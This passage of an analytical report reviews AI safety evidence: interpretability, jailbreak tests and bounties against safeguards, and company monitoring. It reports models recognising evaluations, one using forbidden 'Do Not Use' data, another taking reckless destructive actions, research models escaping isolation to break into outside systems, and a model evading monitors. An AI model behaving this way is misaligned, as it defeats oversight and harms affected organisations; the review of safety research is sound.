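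Nanda's favourite example of simple methods working is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which behaved perfectly in Anthropic's evaluations because it recognised them as evaluations. Researchers measured how the model's activations differed between being told it was in a test and being told it was talking to a real user. They subtracted that difference and could then continue testing. Nanda thinks years of work on reverse engineering contributed almost nothing to this. The example strongly supports simple methods, but a single success doesn't show that they will be enough for models that hide their aims well.

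Defenders of reverse engineering think that simple methods will fail when it matters most. Leo Gao of OpenAI argues in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that a probe picks up a pattern that happened to accompany deception in its training examples, and that a later model may deceive without producing that pattern. Someone who understands the mechanism has a better chance of noticing that it has changed. Gao also disputes that reverse engineering has stalled, and points to his group's work on models in which most connection weights are zero, where researchers have found much simpler circuits.

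The limitations of NLAs are another argument for this side. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the part of an NLA that writes the descriptions is itself a black box, and might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. A probe or sparse autoencoder performs a simpler calculation, which leaves less scope for adding information. The researchers also say that a model might be unable to put some of its own information into words, such as the secret phrase that triggers a planted behaviour, even when a mechanical method can detect it.

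The central question is how much understanding safety requires. Partial methods can be very useful if developers mainly need to investigate suspicious incidents and catch known kinds of misbehaviour, but they may never be enough to show that a very capable model has no hidden aims, however well they score on benchmarks. On present evidence, the pragmatists have the better case about near-term usefulness because their methods have passed some tests. The defenders' claim is about future models, and current benchmarks cannot settle it.

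Anthropic has moved in the same direction as Google DeepMind. Jack Lindsey wrote on 3 December in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team concentrates on catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't reveal in words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, but still does some basic science.

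Lindsey gives two reasons, both based on the models themselves. First, the newest models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, Claude and other systems have misbehaved in ways that affected real people, and investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" at the time. These reasons would motivate a company whether or not it had signed anything in 2023.

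### What would show that the 2027 aim had been met

Amodei set the field's best-known target in his 2025 essay on interpretability. He wrote that Anthropic was aiming to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Unlike the research clause, this target has a date and describes a result. But he did not define "reliably", "most" or "problems", and "by 2027" could mean a deadline a few weeks away or a year away.

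None of the published tests comes close to meeting the aim on a natural reading. In AuditBench, agents given ten guesses per run and tools that used model internals found the behaviour 46.9% of the time on the easiest group of models, averaged across the five tools. On the hardest group, the average across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. NLAs succeeded in at most 15% of their auditing games when they had no training data to search. These figures are a poor guide to what will be possible by the end of 2027, because better tools and stronger investigators could raise them quickly.

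A convincing test would need flaws that the toolmakers had not seen. An outside group could use several training methods to plant different flaws in, say, 100 models, check that each flaw affected the model's behaviour, and mix in 100 models without planted flaws. One team of investigators would then audit the models with interpretability tools, and an equally skilled team would audit them without those tools. If both teams found 80 flaws, most of the flaws would be detectable, but the interpretability tools would not have increased the number found.

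A test with few models can mislead. In a test of 20 flawed models, a method that finds only 40% of flaws in the long run would still find a majority, at least 11, about one time in eight.

The sound models are needed to measure false alarms. Suppose a method catches 90% of flawed models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. If 50 models out of 1,000 have a serious flaw, it will flag 45 of them along with 95 sound ones, so about two-thirds of its alarms will be false. Developers may start to ignore alarms that are wrong so often. AuditBench contains no sound models, so its success rates can't show how often an investigator would wrongly flag one.

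Tests with planted flaws also can't measure how well a method finds problems that arise by themselves. To measure that, a company could give an outsider a sealed record of its interpretability findings before each release. A year later, the outsider would list the serious problems that users, researchers and the company had discovered since, and count how many were in the sealed findings. Some problems would never be discovered, so the count would be incomplete. But if the findings included, for example, 16 of the 20 discovered problems and few false positives, Amodei could reasonably say that the aim had been met.

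## Controlled tests of safeguards against misuse

Attacks on safeguards are easier to score than interpretability methods, and tests since 2024 show that some companies have clearly improved their protection against biological and chemical misuse. Protection against other kinds of misuse is mostly weaker, and breaking the safeguards of two leading models still took few resources in July 2026.

### Measuring robustness

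The most common measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that a system answers under attack. If an attack gets answers to 12 of 200 harmful requests, its success rate is 6%. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that this rate counts an immediate success the same as one that uses the whole budget of attempts. The paper's alternative gives a success less credit the more extra steps it took. *Fair ASR* (2026) instead compares attacks under the same limit on queries to the target, since an attack can look better just because it had more tries.

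Testers can also measure the attacker's effort directly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, records how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, estimates the cost in dollars. These figures are more useful for judging real threats, but they depend heavily on the attacker's skill and tools.

A robustness score means little on its own, because a system that refused every request would be impossible to misuse but also useless. Testers therefore also measure the share of harmless requests that a system refuses and the extra computing power that its safeguards need. Even a refusal rate of 0.38% would mean 3,800 refusals for every million harmless requests.

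### Why many attempts matter

Suppose a system answers a harmful request on 1% of attempts. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries n times has a 1 − 0.99ⁿ chance of at least one success, which is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. If engineers cut the rate to 0.1%, the attacker's chance after 500 attempts falls to 39%. But it rises above 99% again after 5,000 attempts, which a simple program can make overnight.

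*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) argues that success over many attempts measures risk better than success on one, because attackers can automate their attempts and run them in parallel.

The assumption of independence is doubtful, though. The 1% average might come from one request in 100 that the system always answers and 99 it never answers. In that case, 500 attempts at a randomly chosen request would succeed no more often than one attempt. The paper deals with this by making several attempts at each request, estimating how much the success rate varies between requests, and projecting from there. Human attackers learn from refusals, so their fiftieth attempt may be much better than their first, but the company may close their account before they get that far.

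When an attacker needs many answers, assuming that the outcomes are independent makes a safeguard look strong. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) model the making of a weapon as a series of steps and assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each one. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting detailed answers to all ten is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. But an attacker with a universal jailbreak could get answers to nearly all the steps, so most of the important tests look for universal jailbreaks.

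### Constitutional Classifiers

Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic describe the company's main defence against questions about weapons. They wrote a list of permitted and forbidden subjects, which they call a constitution (separate from the document on Claude's character). They then had a model generate examples from the list and trained two classifiers on them. One checks the user's input, and the other checks the answer as the model writes it and can stop it partway through.

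Anthropic tested a prototype with a bug bounty on HackerOne. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively participated. It offered them up to $15,000 to find a single jailbreak that would make Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Sharma and colleagues estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417.

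None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give, and none matched that model's level of detail on more than five. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Few customers would accept that, so the test showed that strong protection was possible but not that it was practical for a company to use.

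Software developer Simon Willison (2025) was disappointed that the goal was a single universal jailbreak, because a jailbreak that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. This is a fair objection to the headline result. Nine reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions at half the normal detail, and Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as one that works on "the vast majority" of questions in a subject, not necessarily all. But Sharma and colleagues also paid for partial successes and reported them. They think many of the high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores suggest, because participants had mostly exploited weaknesses in the grading.

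The bounty also exposed an engineering mistake that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. One apparent universal jailbreak worked only because the system briefly kept sending text after the classifier had flagged it.

Anthropic then built a version of its classifiers that used less computing power and raised fewer false alarms, and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attack prompts aimed at chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86% of the attacks succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. In a sample of 5,000 real conversations, refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Computing use rose by 23.7%. The paper also reports that refusals rose more noticeably for questions about chemistry.

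From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to make a protected version of Claude answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants (apparently counting only those who got past the first question) spent about 3,700 hours on more than 300,000 chats. Nobody got past all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. Anthropic judged one of their jailbreaks universal and another borderline, and paid the four $55,000 in total.

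The challenge was easier than a real attack in some ways. An automatic grader told participants whether each answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout, although in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as it found them. The time limit made the challenge harder, since participants had only a week and a determined attacker might spend months.

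Sharma and colleagues say in a footnote that they did this work as part of Anthropic's commitments under its Responsible Scaling Policy. They don't mention the White House pledge there, which fits the company's own account of what prompted the classifiers.

### The 2026 successor

Anthropic has continued to pay outsiders to attack its classifiers. One invite-only bounty ran until 18 May 2025, and four days later the company moved the participants to a new one for Constitutional Classifiers (*Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, 2025). These programmes cover jailbreaks, unlike the 2024 bounties at Google, Microsoft and Meta, but they are narrow. The published results mostly concern a few questions about weapons, so they can't show how well Claude resists requests for help with fraud or cyberattacks.

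*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results for four successive systems that Anthropic built and tested. The paper counts a jailbreak as a high-risk vulnerability if it gets the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Computing cost of safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Real traffic refused |
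|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: separate classifiers for input and output | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the answer together with the question | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier first, larger one for suspicious cases | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with a probe as the first stage | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

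The most convincing result is the drop in computing overhead. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system adds about 1% to the computation required, compared with 23.7% for the early 2025 version. This gives a company much less reason to switch the safeguard off.

The improvement in robustness is less certain, because testers found so few vulnerabilities. At the previous generation's rate, they would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, in which testers found 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the previous rate. If all four systems were equally hard to break, a split at least this favourable to the newer ones would occur less than 5% of the time. But this calculation assumes that the queries are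 independent, and Anthropic changed the questions and the bounty's rules between some of the tests.

Anthropic's claim of an 87% drop in refusals compares the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from early 2025. The drop was just under a third in Cunningham and colleagues' comparison with the previous generation, which refused 0.073% of traffic. The final system also refused slightly more than the two systems before it.

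Bounty participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. This is weak evidence that nobody could find one. Participants had also found none for the system before it, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the bounty did, with substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic's summary also makes the first generation look slightly stronger than it was. It mentions one universal jailbreak, while Cunningham and colleagues report that later testing found four that got the system to answer every question at half detail, after 27 hours of work on average.

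A jailbreak can also make a model less useful, so an attacker who gets past the safeguards may receive worse advice. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of difficult science questions. The model answered 74.2% correctly in normal use, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The gap between the two attacks suggests, though, that someone could find another that reduces accuracy less.

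The final system relies partly on interpretability because its first stage is a probe. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then combines their scores. The two make partly different mistakes, so together they catch more than either does alone. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for running a separate model as small as Gemma 3 4B.

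This is good evidence that interpretability can contribute to a working safeguard, although the tool used is one of the field's oldest and simplest. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2016 paper on linear probes, so the White House pledge can't have prompted their invention and could at most have encouraged Anthropic to use them.

### The UK AI Security Institute's measurements

Even when a company recruits outsiders to test its safeguards, it chooses the questions, the rules and the results it publishes. Tests by a government institute are more independent, although the UK AI Security Institute partners with the companies.

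The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed 10 minutes to get the earlier system to answer requests about biological misuse, using a weakness that was already public. The later system took more than seven hours, about 40 times as much effort, and required a new universal jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would need far longer. It credits the progress to extra layers of protection, including Anthropic's classifiers and a safety training method at OpenAI.

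The 40-fold figure involves only two systems, which the institute doesn't name. One company may have greatly improved its safeguards, or the later system may have come from a more careful company. The institute also found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested, and these extracted answers almost as accurate as those of an unprotected model.

Progress outside biology was much more limited. Davies (2025), a researcher at the institute, reports in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that a jailbreak took five hours for biological misuse but 10 minutes for other harmful content. Companies have put more work into biology, and the institute suggests that the subject may also be easier to protect. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a pathogen more dangerous. But a request to find a weakness in software may come from a criminal or from the engineer whose job is to fix it,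 so a strict classifier would block a lot of useful work.

Models do not seem to become robust simply by becoming more capable. The institute used attacks from a public competition, the Agent Security Challenge, to compare models' robustness with their scores on a science benchmark. Differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). The institute concludes that robustness depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into its defences. This suggests that a company can't keep its pledge just by releasing more capable models and has to decide to work on robustness. That decision could result from the pledge, the company's own safety framework or fear of a scandal.

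A crowd's total hours can be a misleading measure of how thoroughly a system has been tested. Participants in Anthropic's public challenge took a total of about 3,700 hours to produce one clearly universal jailbreak, while a specialist at the institute broke a well-defended system in little more than seven. The systems and questions differed, but most of the crowd's hours probably came from people with little chance of success. A company that reports thousands of hours of testing may have learned less than it would have from one expert working for two weeks.

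In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated attack that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Once a program automates most of the attack, the hours experts spend may be a poor measure of how hard a system is to jailbreak. Anthropic's automated red-teaming system, which beat the best human submissions to the company's bounties later that year, raises the same problem.

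### Differences between companies

FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., July 2026), the most direct comparison of companies, tested the same 1,500 attacks on four leading models. A program assembled 1,000 of the attacks at random from 67 known techniques, and experts guided the choice of the other 500. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of harmful requests in at least one of five areas: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive, and cyber.

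| Model | Signed the White House pledge? | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert-guided attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | Yes | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | Yes | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google) | Yes | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | No | 63 | 385 | $58 |

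More than three-quarters of the expert-guided attacks on Grok and almost half of those on Gemini were universal, though the experts had not tailored them to either model. By contrast, the $14,000 figure is a statistical lower bound that depends partly on how many attacks the testers tried. The true cost of this kind of search could be much higher, or there may be nothing to find.

Signing the pledge doesn't explain the results. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all signed, but Google's model was far easier to break than the other two companies' models. This gap suggests that the research clause did not hold signatories to a common standard. The only non-signatory did worst, but one company is too few to support a conclusion.

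Anthropic and OpenAI may have had some advantage in this test, because earlier work with FAR.AI had given them a chance to fix the kinds of weaknesses it looks for. FAR.AI had red-teamed versions of Anthropic's classifiers and worked with OpenAI on GPT-5. FAR.AI's *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that GPT-5's safeguards against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse were stronger than those of earlier OpenAI models such as o3, which is useful outside evidence of improvement at OpenAI.

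Timm and colleagues also tested some older models and found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 either, so the two leading companies' results were not limited to one release. xAI's results were mixed. Expert-guided attacks produced ten universal jailbreaks for biology on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better in the other four areas and had more universal jailbreaks overall under random search. Cyber was the cheapest area to break on Grok 4.5, at $24. xAI appears to have strengthened its safeguards for biology, which attracts the most attention, and neglected the other areas.

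*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that every weakness the testers found belonged to a known class of attack, and that other companies were already using defences against those attacks. If that is right, Google and xAI could have closed much of the gap without new research, by applying what their competitors had published. A promise to advance research would not oblige them to apply existing defences.

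### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The main objection to many of these results is that testers prepared the attacks in advance. Real attackers adjust each attempt to the system's previous responses, so a defence that stops every attack on a fixed list may still fail. Timm and colleagues excluded attacks that adapt to the target. FAR.AI's head, Adam Gleave, acknowledges in The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* that the leaderboard is deliberately not the hardest possible test.

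In Anthropic's automated test from early 2025, Sharma and colleagues found that no single technique for altering the prompts got answers to all ten questions. They took this as a sign that the classifiers protected against universal jailbreaks. Within days, a participant in Anthropic's public challenge found a universal jailbreak for a similar system.

Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* compares single-message attacks with attacks that continue over several messages on 15 models. Cisco sells security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but the comparison is informative. Single-message attacks succeeded 2.19% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 2.74% against GPT-5.4, which made the two models look almost equally robust. Longer attacks succeeded 11.16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and more than twice as often, 24.68%, against GPT-5.4. The success rate against Google's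 Gemini 3 Pro was more than 54 percentage points higher for longer attacks than for single-message ones.

Longer attacks did not always work better than single messages. They succeeded less often against three Amazon models, which suggests that the two tests differed in more than persistence. Attacks on one version of Grok 4.1 Fast had a success rate almost 45 percentage points lower when Cisco turned on the model's reasoning mode. A customer who uses the model through another company's product may not know whether that mode is on.

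Defenders of these safeguards can reply that making attacks harder is progress even if no system is unbreakable. A system that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop someone who would give up after ten minutes. Longer attacks also leave more evidence and give the company more time to notice them. This argument is strongest for impulsive or unskilled attackers, who are also most likely to need a chatbot's help with biology.

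Safeguards offer less protection when attackers can share their work. The UK AI Security Institute's expert needed only 10 minutes to jailbreak the earlier of the two systems tested because someone had already published the weakness. A jailbreak that takes one person a week to develop may take the next person almost no time to use, until the company learns of it and fixes the problem. The time an attack takes therefore depends on how quickly companies respond as well as on how strong their safeguards were on the day of the test.

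Attackers can also choose the weakest model. If one system costs more than $14,000 to break and another of similar ability costs $58, the first company's safeguards protect its reputation but do little to stop a determined attacker. Safeguards benefit the public most when the best-protected models are the only ones with a dangerous ability.

Such a lead can give governments and companies time to prepare. The UK AI Security Institute calls this time an "adaptation buffer", the period between when defenders learn of a dangerous ability and when malicious people can easily use it. But models that anyone can download eventually catch up, and their users can remove the safeguards. Davies reports that such models were about 15 times easier to compromise. In July 2026 the institute estimated that the best downloadable models were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed models in cyber abilities,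 compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

Developers of downloadable models could try to leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. In October 2026 the institute reported that this worked well for protein models and did little damage to their other abilities. However, the protection might not last if someone trained the model further.

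## What is seen in released systems

Methods that do well in tests protect people only once companies apply them to the models they release. Anthropic reports interpretability findings in its system cards, OpenAI runs detectors that monitor its models' internal activity, and both companies have strengthened their safeguards against biological misuse since 2025. But Anthropic has also released models after finding worrying evidence in their internals, and when OpenAI shelved a model in September 2026, it cited the model's behaviour in tests.

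### Internal evidence in Anthropic's system cards

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, was good at recognising tests. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that it called out its testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, much more often than earlier models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* reports results on 100 "honeypots", scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. The model said it suspected a test in over 80% of them and misbehaved in none. This result is hard to interpret, because the model might behave worse if it thought the situation was real. Dataconomy's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 flags its own AI safety tests* (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside group that took part in the testing, could not rule out that the model's low rates of deception were due to its suspecting a test.

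To investigate, Anthropic's researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, an interpretability tool, on a version of the model from late in its training. They then compared the features of an early version with those of the final one. On tests of misbehaviour, several features for fake or fictional content were among the ten that had strengthened most. For the honeypots, the researchers measured these features only while the model read the prompt, so they could not simply reflect suspicions the model had already written down.

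The researchers then suppressed 14 internal patterns that seemed related to suspicion. Ten were features, and the other four were differences between the activations for two prompts, such as one describing a fictional scenario and one describing a real one. The model mentioned tests less often and, in some settings, misbehaved more. In one scenario, it had to train a content filter and had access to real user data marked "Do Not Use". It normally left the data alone, but when the researchers suppressed the feature for fake or suspicious content, it used the data and acknowledged that this broke the rules.

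This is decent evidence that suspicion improved the model's behaviour. Suppressing random features had weaker effects than suppressing the most important of the 14 patterns, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the result. But misbehaviour didn't rise in every test, and even with the patterns suppressed, the final model behaved about as well as its predecessors or better. Anthropic also concedes that some of the patterns might combine suspicion with ideas about right and wrong. In ordinary responses, without suppression, the features predicted misbehaviour only weakly.

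In its account of the same model, Anthropic is more cautious than Neel Nanda and gives sparse autoencoders more credit. The two patterns whose suppression had the broadest effects were a simple difference between prompts, the kind of method Nanda favours, and the autoencoder feature for fake or suspicious content. The researchers found that feature by looking for whatever had changed most during training. This fits Nanda's own view that autoencoders are best at suggesting explanations nobody had thought of.

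Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a warning that its tests might underrate the model's risk, and recommended that examining models' internals become a standard part of testing before release. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic said it was withholding the full results of some tests of its next model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which involved blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. It did so because the model had often said that it recognised the tests, and Anthropic expected that it also recognised them when it didn't say so.

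Later system cards extended the method to other problems. Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes left out concerning information about Anthropic, and the company followed up by monitoring the model's features. *White-Box Interpretability*, an online digest of Anthropic's methods, reports that researchers examined features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion" in Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model from 2026. *Section 4a* of the same digest reports that features related to rule-breaking and concealment were often active while the model misbehaved, even when its written reasoning gave no hint of either.

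The feature labels should be interpreted cautiously. A feature that activates on text about concealment shows that the model is representing the idea, which is weaker evidence than showing that the model intends to conceal something.

Mythos Preview also provides the clearest example of interpretability researchers having a formal role in a decision about access. Before Anthropic's staff could use the model in tools that let it act for them, a team from alignment, interpretability and security had 24 hours to test it. They ran about 12 kinds of assessment and found no evidence of coherent harmful goals. However, *Section 4a* reports that the check missed the most concerning behaviours, which emerged later.

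Worrying interpretability evidence does not necessarily stop a release, either. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability evidence indicates "it is aware that these actions are transgressive". Anthropic still released the model, and according to its announcement it judged the overall level of misbehaviour to be low and similar to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The decision may have been reasonable, but it rested on how often the model misbehaved, while the interpretability evidence helped to explain the misbehaviour.

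Models can still recognise tests. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions tests significantly more often than earlier models did, and that the model appears largely able to distinguish tests from real use in its internal activity. The company says the effects on behaviour have been modest so far. Anthropic can therefore use interpretability to measure this weakness in its tests, but it still needs more realistic tests to fix it.

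### Detectors at OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models mainly for monitoring. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read a model's internal activity at every token it produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. These investigators use more computing power and examine the model's reasoning and actions. OpenAI requires this monitoring for training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. The system adds roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

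OpenAI also monitors GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, whenever customers use it with tools. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this system as parallel to the internal one. Google DeepMind researchers reported in January 2026 that Google uses probes in Gemini to detect misuse. So at least three signatories, including Anthropic, have put a simple form of interpretability into their products.

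To judge whether a model recognises tests, OpenAI looks for "metagaming", meaning reasoning about how testers will grade, reward or monitor the model. OpenAI (2026) explains in the change log for GPT-6 Astra's system card that it currently measures this only in the model's written reasoning. The limitation matters because Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating information, and better at controlling what it writes. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it sometimes could. Transformer raises the concern that Astra may behave well in OpenAI's tests because it recognises them. OpenAI says the results show the importance of auditing methods that go beyond written reasoning, which is a good argument for the kind of work Anthropic did on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

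Two incidents suggest that OpenAI's monitoring has improved. In July 2026 one of its research models escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was not monitoring every such test, and it began treating the matter as a security incident only on 5 July, the day after an internal service the model was exploiting failed. On 20 September another model used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report.

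Staff took two and a half hours to stop the model, which was longer than detection had taken. Under OpenAI's August policy, they had 30 minutes to dismiss a top-priority alert or pause the work. OpenAI has since built a central control that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds. The faster detection in September is evidence for the monitoring system as a whole, but it doesn't show how much the internal detectors contributed, because the system also monitors the model's words and actions.

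### When companies switched on stronger safeguards

Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could no longer rule out, as it had for earlier models, that the model could give dangerous help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make a biological or chemical weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model could do this, but considered the uncertainty sufficient reason to act. The safeguards included the classifiers that were later tested through bounties.

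OpenAI made a similar decision that July for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. Under its safety framework, it treated the system as having "High" capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI added classifiers, monitoring, and penalties for accounts that broke the rules.

Tests of what the model could do, combined with a policy written in advance, led each company to add safeguards without waiting for a known attack. This is the best evidence that research on misuse has affected released products, because the safeguards changed what millions of users could get from a chatbot. The evidence that the White House pledge caused the change is much weaker. The pledge may have encouraged the companies to write their safety frameworks, but fear of helping a terrorist would have been sufficient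 reason to write them.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming Astra model had "critical" cyber capabilities. It expanded its tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* cites Axios' view that this was possibly the first time a leading AI company had slowed one of its own models over cyber risk.

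The slowdown was short. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and it restarted its largest training run on 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Six days later it released GPT-6 Astra, although it had concluded that the model did reach Critical, the highest danger level in its framework. It said the model was "significantly more robust to jailbreaks" than GPT-5.6 Sol and that it had strengthened the protections against harmful cyber use. The framework thus affected how and when OpenAI released the model but did not prevent the release.

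Safeguards can also determine who gets a model. Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 are the same underlying model. *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic offered Mythos 5 to selected partners and Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, to paying customers in general. The next pair followed the same pattern, and *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as Mythos 5.1 with classifiers added. OpenAI likewise reserves some of its cyber and life-science capabilities for defenders and researchers it has vetted. Classifiers let a company sell the public a model it might otherwise have to restrict, which gives the company a commercial reason to improve them whatever it has promised.

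### What threat reports can and cannot measure

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese government had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations worldwide. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, including finding weaknesses, writing attack code and sorting stolen data, and that people stepped in only for a few important decisions. Claude also made mistakes, such as reporting stolen passwords that didn't work.

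The attackers got past Claude's training to refuse such requests by dividing the operation into small tasks that looked innocent and telling the model it was doing defensive tests for a security company. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for about ten days, banned the accounts and warned the victims. Its monitoring detected the misuse that refusal training had failed to stop, but too late to prevent every intrusion.

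Anthropic had reported an earlier case in August 2025, in which a criminal used Claude Code to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand money to keep it private. Both cases involved cyberattacks, the area where the UK AI Security Institute and FAR.AI found that safeguards were often weaker than for biology.

Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved no malicious user, so they provide little evidence about robustness against misuse. In the Hugging Face case, for example, OpenAI's model attacked another company's systems during a test. Isolation and monitoring can limit harm from both a misbehaving model and a malicious customer.

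The number of cases in companies' threat reports each year depends on how much misuse companies detect as well as on how much occurs, so it does not reliably measure progress. The figures below are hypothetical.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations with the model | 100 million | 400 million |
| Serious attempts at misuse | 1,000 | 800 |
| Share of attempts the company detects | 5% | 20% |
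| Cases the company can report | 50 | 160 |
| Reported cases per million conversations | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Actual attempts per million conversations | 10 | 2 |

The number of reported cases more than triples, although attempts at misuse fall by a fifth. Dividing by the number of conversations helps only a little, because the reported rate falls by 20% while the true rate falls by 80%. If attackers instead learn to hide better or move to a model they can run themselves, the company will report fewer cases even though misuse has not declined.

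Companies also choose which cases of misuse to publish. A report may describe ten cases in detail because they are new or instructive, and leave out others. The number published may then depend on how many staff are available to write reports. A careful company that detects more misuse could also look worse than one that never searches for it.

Detection methods are changing quickly. OpenAI now uses AI agents and human reviewers together to look for past misuse, and can connect evidence from several accounts, according to 日本時事新聞's summary of OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*. This should help with attackers who split a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. It will probably also raise the number of known cases, but such a rise would not mean that robustness had declined.

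A company could better estimate the real rate of attempted misuse by testing its own detection. It could hire people to imitate attackers without telling the staff who monitor accounts. If those staff caught 30 of 100 imitations and found 60 real cases in the same period, the best estimate would be 60 ÷ 0.3 = 200 real attempts. Real attackers may hide more carefully than paid imitators, in which case the true number would be higher. But a company that repeated the test every year could still tell whether its detection was improving.

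Even a reliable count of attempts would not show how much harm the safeguards prevented. After a chatbot refuses a request, the user may give up, find the answer in a book or turn to another company's model, and the account logs look the same in all three cases.

### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

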